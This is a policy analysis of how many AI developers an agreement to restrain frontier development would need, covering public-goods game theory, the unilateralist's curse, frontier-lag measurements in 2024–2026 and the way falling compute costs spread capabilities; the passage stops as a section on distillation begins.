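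Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and its experiments strongly confirmed this. A member who contributes too little to a weakest-link good also loses by it, whereas a gunner defending against a missile can hope that someone else will hit it.

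AI agreements involve both kinds of good. Withholding a dangerous model is close to a weakest-link good, because one release undoes everybody's restraint. A reliable way to detect deception in models would be a best-shot good, since one developer could find it and publish it. If each developer had an independent 20% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 49% with three developers and 99% with twenty, provided they don't all wait for someone else to do the research.

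A limit on development speed falls between a simple-sum good and a weakest-link good, because the damage from a breach depends on how far behind the developer responsible is. Cornes (2007) analysed such intermediate cases in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calling them "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods.

### The unilateralist's curse

A weakest-link agreement can fail even if every party wants what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group in which any member can take an irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member acts if they estimate that the step would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it, but the most optimistic member decides for everybody. The more members there are, the more optimistic that member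 is likely to be.

In the model, each member's estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the step is a bad idea, but a single member still takes it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member takes it rises to about 50% with four members and 97% with twenty.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

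The same arithmetic applies whether parties hold back for selfish reasons or by agreement. If each party holds back from releasing a dangerous model with probability 0.95, all of them hold back with probability 0.86 when there are three parties, 0.60 when there are ten and 0.36 when there are twenty. The arithmetic also applies when any party can block something good. If a treaty needs twenty ratifications and each government ratifies with probability 0.95, the treaty enters into force with probability 0.36.

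These figures assume that the parties decide independently, which is doubtful for AI developers. They read the same research, hire from one another and may answer to the same regulator. If all twenty obeyed one regulator that ordered restraint with probability 0.95, the chance of universal restraint would be 0.95 rather than 0.36. If ten obeyed Washington and ten obeyed Beijing, and each government independently ordered restraint with that same probability, the chance would be 0.90. The real chance for twenty developers is probably well above 0.36. But shared judgment also creates a danger, because developers that rely on the same mistaken safety test will all release their systems together.

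Cooperation can also become harder because each developer's temptation to release a capability grows as others withhold it. If nineteen developers withhold a capability that customers want, the twentieth has the market to itself.

Some developers are also less careful than others. If three developers each hold back with probability 0.99 and a fourth with probability 0.6, all four hold back with probability 0.58, slightly less than for ten developers at 0.95 each. One reckless newcomer can therefore do more damage than several ordinary ones, so the danger depends on more than the number of developers. It also depends on the number of decisions. If three developers each hold back with probability 0.95 on four separate occasions, the probability that all three hold back every time is only 0.54.

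Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning parties correct for the curse by acting less readily than their own judgment suggests. In one version of their model, a party that would act on any positive estimate if it were the only one should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 if there are two parties, and at least 1 if there are four. Parties can apply this rule without talking to each other, but it doesn't restrain a party that cares mainly about its own profits.

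Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often contain the problem. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories.

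A blunter criticism is that unilateral action has often been good for the world. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not bear out their principle. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to every controversial invention, but it is less reassuring about published model weights, because nobody can recall them if releasing them turns out to be a mistake.

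### Ways to offset the effect of numbers

**Issue linkage** lets the parties punish a cheat by withholding cooperation on another issue. In Oye's example, a government that fears a rival will devalue its currency threatens to retaliate in trade, where the two countries deal with each other continually. Trade restrictions served a similar purpose in the Montreal Protocol.

Linkage helps most when members can exclude only the cheat. If members of the game above could exclude a cheat from the payout, the others would still gain 0.5 a round each. They would then have no reason to forgive, and Barrett's limit of three would disappear. AI developers could exclude a cheat from shared incident reports and safety tests, although these may be worth little compared with a lead over rivals. Cutting off a cheat's access to chips would be a much stronger threat.

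**Institutions** can pool the work of monitoring, so that twenty parties rely on one inspectorate instead of each watching the other nineteen. An institution can also define cheating in advance. Oye cites CoCom, through which the United States and its allies kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union. Its members disagreed about how important some goods were but shared a list of forbidden exports, so selling an unlisted good gave nobody cause to retaliate. Clear definitions and good inspectors should also reduce the mistaken accusations that did so much damage to the group of twenty. But setting up an institution takes a good deal of cooperation, as Oye admits, and the parties that most need one may be the least able to create it.

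Parties can also divide a large commitment into steps. A developer that does not trust a rival enough to pause for a year might pause for a month, and then for another if the rival kept its commitment. Smaller steps reduce how much a party can gain by cheating before the others notice.

**Smaller subgroups** avoid the problems of having many parties by leaving most of them out. They usually produce a smaller gain, and the excluded parties may suffer from the arrangement and try to undermine it. In the 1930s, countries formed exclusive trading zones. Britain responded to its shrinking share of the market by securing preferential access to its empire and working to undermine other countries' preferential agreements.

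Subgroups also suit some aims better than others. Two countries can open their markets to each other regardless of what other countries do. But a single outside supplier can undermine an embargo by giving the target the technology it wants, and an agreement to withhold a dangerous model is vulnerable in the same way.

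## How many developers are now at or near the frontier?

In early December 2026, three companies were at the frontier and about ten were within a year of it. At least twelve had trained a model above the European Union's main compute threshold. The difference between three and ten matters for an agreement because, in repeated games, the first few extra parties cause most of the harm to cooperation.

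### Counting by training compute

The simplest method is to count the developers that have crossed a fixed threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. They came from twelve developers: seven American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, now SpaceXAI), three Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now Z.ai), one French (Mistral) and one Saudi (Aramco). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of the 33.

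The count is approximate because many developers don't disclose their training compute. Epoch AI often had to estimate it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models may belong on the list.

Crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP line is also an imperfect sign that a developer is near the frontier. Inflection and Aramco got onto the list with models at or barely above that line, but neither was close to the frontier in 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot are near the frontier but missing from the list. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a tenth of its rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out less than six months earlier and scores only two points higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

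The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. Its median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. The number of developers will be smaller than these totals, since one company can train several such models a year.

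The largest training runs are also growing about 4.6-fold a year, a rate that would make them about 2,000 times larger after five years. In 2030, a model trained with just over 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore use a tiny fraction of the compute of the leading models. In the same median projection, only 11 models that year use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest (3 in the conservative scenario, 56 in the aggressive one). The figure of over 200 is therefore useful for thinking about misuse of abilities that were once rare, but it is a poor guide to how many developers would have to agree to slow down.

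### Counting by distance from the best model

The alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier. This needs a common scale, because a benchmark that separates one year's models is often too easy for the next year's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a way to build one, and Epoch AI's capabilities index works on the same principle. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the model's expected score on it is

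1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers choose the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

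On this scale, a developer is within three months of the frontier if its best public model scores at least as high as the world's best public model did three months earlier. Epoch AI's scores give these counts for 2 September of each year:

| Year | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Chinese developers within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
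| 2026 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The number of developers right behind the leader has not grown in two years. The number within a year of the frontier doubled to ten, and all of that increase came between 2024 and 2025. Ten is a generous figure, because a count ten days later would have found only seven. That count would have compared developers with the frontier after 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, raised it by almost seven points.

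The clearer change is in where the developers are based. The five in 2024 were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Mistral. By 2026 Mistral had dropped out, and the ten were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot were within six months of the frontier.

Any of these counts could be off by one or two. Thinking Machines is above the twelve-month line by less than 0.2 points, and a typical recent score is uncertain by about two points either way. The 2024 count may be one too low, because xAI had released Grok-2 that August but only a December version has a score. The 2026 row includes no model released after 2 August.

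Positions also change quickly, because developers release major models only a few times a year. Google was nearly nine months behind in the September 2026 count. By 30 October, its Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, with 59 points to Anthropic's 58 and OpenAI's 57. Meta had 50, Moonshot had 46, and no other developer had more than 35.

Meta's score of 50 matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September, and Raschka found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro level with the same model. On 3 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three months of the frontier. Moonshot, at 93 days, was just outside that range, and Meta probably was too. Amazon was within six months, at 177 days. SpaceXAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and almost certainly Z.ai were within a year. That again makes ten developers within a year of the frontier, six American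 and four Chinese.

Half of those ten publish the weights of large models: Moonshot, Amazon, DeepSeek, Z.ai and, for some of its models, Alibaba. The three leaders keep their best models *closed*, so customers can use them only through a service the developer controls. OpenAI did release an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5, but it scored nine points lower.

### How far behind are the followers?

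Lag is a backward-looking measure of how long ago the frontier passed the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) contrasts it with the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. A government preparing for a dangerous capability to spread would want to know the forward-looking gap, but it can only be forecast.

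The time since the frontier was at a follower's current level can differ greatly from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had been on average four months, or eight points, behind the closed frontier. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and a follower improving at that rate would need seven months to gain eight points. The forward-looking gap is longer because the frontier had just risen unusually fast.

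In July 2026, Scaling01 forecast when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The central estimate was eleven months after the announcement, or about eight and a half if Moonshot kept to its own trend. Moonshot seems to have taken seven months at most. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model scored higher on the index Raschka used than Claude Fable 5, which is roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. However, the forecast used Epoch AI's index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro may do less well.

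Estimates of a single model's backward-looking lag vary with the index used and the uncertainty in its score. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put it about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored between a model from February and one from March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The frontier passed the lower figure in December 2025 and the upper one in late April 2026, so the lag at announcement could have been about three to seven months.

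The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka reports lags on the day a model's weights were released: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Each model's lag is shortest on that day. Kimi K3's had grown to about 195 days by the time Moonshot released its successor's weights, and averaged 145 days over the period. An average over time, like Epoch AI's four months, will therefore usually be longer than the best release-day figures.

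The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or by failing to keep the questions out of their training data, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. A comparison on 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 supports this. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions are secret. The second figure may be too high, because testers often ran the open models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade their performance, and developers of closed models had had access to some of the supposedly private questions. Still, the general indexes that give lags of three or four months probably understate the gap.

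The lag in a dangerous skill may be more useful for an agreement about dangerous capabilities than the overall lag. Britain's AI Security Institute tested open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open model when it came out. Epoch AI estimated in October that its successor, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months on cyber.

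### Is the lag shrinking?

The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are catching up with the frontier. Epoch AI's figure for their lag rose from an average of three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. In the comparison on 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. But AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities, which had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, had narrowed. It also cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

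Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leading laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open models caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it had taken in the era before. The cycle convincingly explains why estimates made a few months apart disagree. The evidence for the halving is weaker, because three eras allow only two comparisons and the researchers chose the models and benchmarks for each era themselves.

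These figures count only released models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got a model of similar capability, Claude Fable 5, only on 9 June. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, which matched Fable 5, was 177 days behind counting from Fable 5's release and 282 days behind counting from February. The February version may not have been as good as the one Anthropic later announced, and followers have unreleased models too, but leaders probably hold back more. Scaling01 suspects that in mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding their most capable models partly because the legal position on releasing them was unclear.

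When leading developers withhold their strongest models, followers can appear to have caught up when they haven't. If the leaders agreed not to release anything stronger, the public frontier would stop advancing, and the followers' published scores would soon reach it even if the leaders continued their internal work as before.

### Are the leaders pulling away?

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, more laboratories than usual appeared to be near the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50 on its Intelligence Index in mid-July, up from two in early June. SpaceXAI was six points behind the leader and Z.ai was nine behind. For most of the period since late 2022, only one or two laboratories had been at the front.

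At the end of October, only two of the four laboratories that had joined the leaders that summer, Meta and Moonshot, were still anywhere near them on Artificial Analysis's measure. SpaceXAI was 24 points behind the leader and Z.ai 27, although both had released new models. These gaps can't be compared directly with the summer's, because Artificial Analysis had since introduced harder tests, which tend to spread the scores out.

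The number of developers that appear to be near the frontier depends a good deal on how hard the test is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that top performance is converging, based on ratings calculated from people's votes for the better of two models. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points. xAI and Google were within ten points of it, while OpenAI was 22 behind, Alibaba 54 and DeepSeek 79. If the points work as they do in chess, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's 61% of the time.

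The results are very different on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of professional work. Anthropic's best model scored 50.6% and OpenAI's 33.9%. Moonshot and Alibaba scored 16.7% each, and Meta and Google 16.1% each, though Google's entry was not its strongest model. Voters may see little difference between models that are all good enough for everyday questions. Long, difficult jobs are closer to what worries people about advanced AI, and far fewer developers are competitive on them.

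From GPT-4 in March 2023 to August 2026, every model that set a new high on Epoch AI's index came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. After reasoning models arrived, OpenAI set ten of the thirteen new records.

The top developers may stay ahead because they have more money. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The top developers also have far more computing capacity.

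Some followers have become less open as well. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when the model was close to the best in the world. In 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service, and the open version it released later scored 25 on Artificial Analysis's October leaderboard, against 50 for Meta's best closed model. Alibaba has alternated between open and closed models. Epoch AI lists its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as closed, but by September 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked another of its large models, Qwen3.8 2.4T, among the best with open weights.

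In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, written in spring 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that more and more companies will release small open models, while fewer and fewer will release open models near the frontier. Training a competitive model is starting to cost billions of dollars, and a company that gives one away gives up the revenue it could earn by selling access. Lambert expects Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all to show signs of financial strain in the coming years if they keep giving away their best models. He thinks the companies that depend on open models will eventually have to pay for them jointly.

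The months since have gone against the prediction. Moonshot published two models that were each about three months behind the frontier or less. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and *GLM-5.3*, a post in Lambert's own newsletter, Interconnects, asked how such a small model could be matching the leading public American ones. Amazon, which has ample money, joined in on 1 December. Lambert said the change would take years to become obvious, and the argument about cost is a good one, but it applies to start-ups that need to make money from their models. A company that makes its money from cloud computing or chips may be happy to give models away, and a government may be willing to pay for them.

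### Leaders, followers and downloaders

The number of leading developers has not grown. Meta and Moonshot are the most likely to join the leaders, but neither has yet built a model more capable than every earlier model.

The number of developers within a year of the frontier grew from five in September 2024 to ten in September 2026, and the number of Chinese developers among them rose from zero to four. Most of that growth had happened by late 2025. The group's membership has also changed, with Mistral dropping out and Amazon joining.

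The number of downloaders has probably grown the most. Fireworks, which runs open models for paying customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. Individuals can also run better models at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

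The number of companies needed for an agreement to slow down therefore depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stopped on 3 December 2026, and the companies behind them had then advanced as fast as the leaders had over the same range of capabilities. Meta and Moonshot would have caught up in about three months and Amazon in about six. A pause of a few weeks would have needed only the three leaders, all American, while a six-month pause would have needed at least six companies, including one in China.

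## How do cheaper compute and better algorithms let more developers in?

A developer can usually match last year's best model for much less than the leader spent on it. Chips perform more operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms and data let a model reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. Training a program to label a standard set of pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) studied how falling costs like these affect the number of developers and the lead of the biggest spenders.

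### The access effect and the performance effect

In their model, a developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware determines how many operations, b, those dollars buy, so b = f_h(i). Algorithms determine how much performance, p, the operations produce, so p = f_a(b). Putting the two together gives

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve over time, so the same performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The same spending also buys more performance each year, which they call the *performance effect*, and the biggest spenders benefit from it as much as anyone.

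One illustration uses three actors whose budgets never change: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company that spends less and wants AI in its products, and an individual with very little money. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with a certain new ability, Capability X. After one round of improvements in compute and algorithms, only the large investor can. The company can afford it after a second round and the individual after a third. By then the large investor has a much better model.

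Suppose X costs $1 billion when the large investor first trains it, and the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year. A company with $100 million can train X after 2.1 years, and an individual with $1 million after 6.3 years. In general, if the leader spends R times as much as a follower, and costs fall by a factor of g each year, the follower arrives

ln R / ln g

years after the leader. The date doesn't appear in this formula. The company is 2.1 years behind on X and will be 2.1 years behind on whatever the leader achieves next, so the lead stays constant while one capability after another spreads.

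If performance has a ceiling, however, other developers catch up with the leader. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing by spending more on them.

### How fast is training getting cheaper?

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful.

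Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study of language models, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. That study covered only the first stage of training, and its data ended in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold annual fall with its main method, and about tenfold and twentyfold with two others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

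The highest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The paper tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach a given score between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year across scores, and by 60-fold in a weighted average. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same.

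These figures disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's excludes gains from better data, which may be most of the total. MIRI's measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that another has already reached. This is more relevant to diffusion, although it may include followers' gains from training on stronger models' outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, and describes the evidence as pretty shoddy.

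An annual rate of algorithmic progress also doesn't show which developers benefit most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with thirty times that many. If most improvements work like this, developers with large compute budgets gain more from them than those with small ones, and better algorithms widen access less than a single rate implies. However, the experiments were tiny, and the paper's conclusions about large models depend on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude.

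Leading developers also keep their improvements to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect such secrets to reach other developers mainly when employees change jobs, details leak or someone else has the same idea.

### From $1 billion to $37 million

If a capability costs $1 billion to train today and gets three times cheaper each year, it will cost about $37 million after three years. The threefold rate is a cautious assumption. Chips alone improve about 1.5-fold a year, so algorithms need only double in efficiency each year to reach it, and doubling is the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The table shows the results for other rates, assuming chips keep improving by 49% a year.

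| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly fall in total cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2.4× | $419 million | $176 million | $74 million |
| 2× | 3× | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| 6× | 9× | $112 million | $13 million | $1.4 million |
| 10× | 15× | $67 million | $4.5 million | $0.3 million |

As a rough guess, a hundred or so companies and a few dozen governments could find $1 billion for a training run, though very few would risk it. Thousands of companies, most governments, the richest universities and many wealthy individuals could pay $37 million, and a small business could pay $300,000.

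Far fewer organisations train very large AI models than could afford to. GPT-4, which in 2023 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, reportedly cost up to $100 million. Many companies had the money to train a model of that size by mid-2025, but Epoch AI found only twelve developers that had done so.

The final training run is only part of the expense of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for research and experiments. A newcomer also needs skilled engineers and access to many chips at once. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a frontier model requires 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The number needed to train a given model falls as algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, if algorithmic efficiency triples each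 year, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024.

Perhaps the main reason is that hardly anyone needs to train their own model to get a capability that is already three years old. A company that wants the capability can rent or download a model that has it, unless every developer with such a model withholds it. In that case, the people who still have a reason to pay for training would include those who want the capability precisely because nobody will sell it to them.

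### Using a model is much cheaper than training one

A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, as Barnett points out. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of using AI to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

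The price of a given level of AI capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Across 3,208 models, posted prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models generate so much more text. The estimates probably differ partly because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest option, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. Someone who wants a particular dangerous ability would look for the cheapest option, but if the work takes many steps, Zhu's price per task may be closer to what they would pay.

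Cheaper access to AI models does not by itself bring in new developers. In the example above, OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of capability. OpenAI's customers are also easier to control than people who download an open model, because OpenAI can refuse their requests or close their accounts.

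Falling costs also help people who download models instead of training their own. Epoch AI found that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within about a year, based on four measures that include tests of science and general knowledge and people's votes for the better answer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* points out that billions of people have access to models that run on a personal computer. But someone with far more compute had to train those models first. A model that answers questions as well as last year's best may still be worse at long tasks. The strongest open models are much too large for a home computer, since their weights take up around a terabyte.

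So cheaper use mostly adds users and downloaders, and cheaper training adds followers. This distinction may not last. Barnett warns that running models able to do AI research could be enough to produce rapid algorithmic progress. A group that could afford to run such a model, but not to train one, might then use it to make training cheaper.

### The leaders are spending more

New capabilities are getting more expensive to develop, even as old ones get cheaper. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Much of this money goes to serving customers, but the largest training runs are also growing far faster than better chips alone would allow.

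In the earlier example, the company with $100 million took 2.1 years to match a $1 billion model. If the leader spends $3 billion on next year's model, the company will need 3.1 years to match that one. If the leader keeps tripling its spending, the lag grows by a year every year, even though every existing capability keeps getting cheaper. If the company also triples its budget each year, its lag stays at about one year. Whether falling costs let a follower keep up therefore depends a good deal on whether it can raise more money.

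The leaders' advantage in chips is large. Epoch AI measures capacity by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI's capacity had grown 17-fold in two years.

China has no single data centre on the scale of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images of its cooling equipment. The estimate is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, which is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The share may be nearer 5%, since Epoch AI (2026) elsewhere puts Colossus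 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap between the largest Chinese and American sites will probably widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million, or 26 times as many. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese developers are nevertheless trying to expand. DeepSeek reportedly plans to buy Huawei chips for a one-gigawatt data centre, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. By comparison, Horinger's servers draw 170 megawatts.

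Comparing single sites gives only a rough guide to the compute developers can use, because a developer may train at several sites and Horinger probably has many users. But if a follower did have a fourteenth of a leader's compute, it would be 2.4 years behind with fixed budgets and costs falling threefold a year. If costs fell 15-fold a year and both developers tripled their spending annually, it would still be about eight months behind. Moonshot's best model was only about three months behind the public frontier in early December 2026.

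Either the leaders have unreleased models that put them further ahead than they appear, or followers have some other way to make up for a shortage of chips, such as copying. Having the most compute also doesn't guarantee the best model. SpaceX has the largest data centre and rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models are better than SpaceX's. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but led the field a year later.

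### Why a dangerous capability spreads even if the lead does not shrink

Other developers can reach a dangerous capability without closing the gap with the leader, because the level at which a model becomes dangerous in a particular way stays roughly fixed. Suppose a model needs a score of 100 to help someone cause an epidemic, the leader gains 10 points a year, and two followers stay 10 and 20 points behind. When the leader reaches 100, it is the only developer with the capability and can withhold it alone. Two years later, the leader is still 10 points ahead of its nearest rival, but all three developers have the capability and would all have to agree to withhold it.

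Pilz and colleagues think the leader can use its advantage for defence. A company with a better model can find and fix software weaknesses before people with weaker models exploit them. Even when its model is no better than theirs, it can run many more copies. Defence works less well in biology, where a very capable model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. The lead helps only if the leader recognises the danger and someone acts on it before followers develop the same capability.

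The leading developers may not be the first to encounter every danger. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A similarly specialised tool could help design weapons, and a laboratory far behind the frontier could afford to train it.

Costs also keep falling during a pause. If the leaders stop training larger models while chipmakers and outside researchers carry on, a follower with a tenth of their budget can match them after 2.1 years if costs fall threefold a year, or after ten months if they fall 15-fold a year. Costs would probably fall more slowly if the leaders also stopped their research, since followers learn from it. Barnett expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to need some limits on research as well as on training, and considers algorithmic progress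 almost impossible to reverse.

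## How much can a follower gain by copying the leaders?

Moonshot stays only about three months behind leaders with far more compute. Copying may be part of the reason, since falling costs do not fully explain the small gap. A follower can adopt a leader's ideas or train its own model on outputs from the leader's model.

### How distillation works

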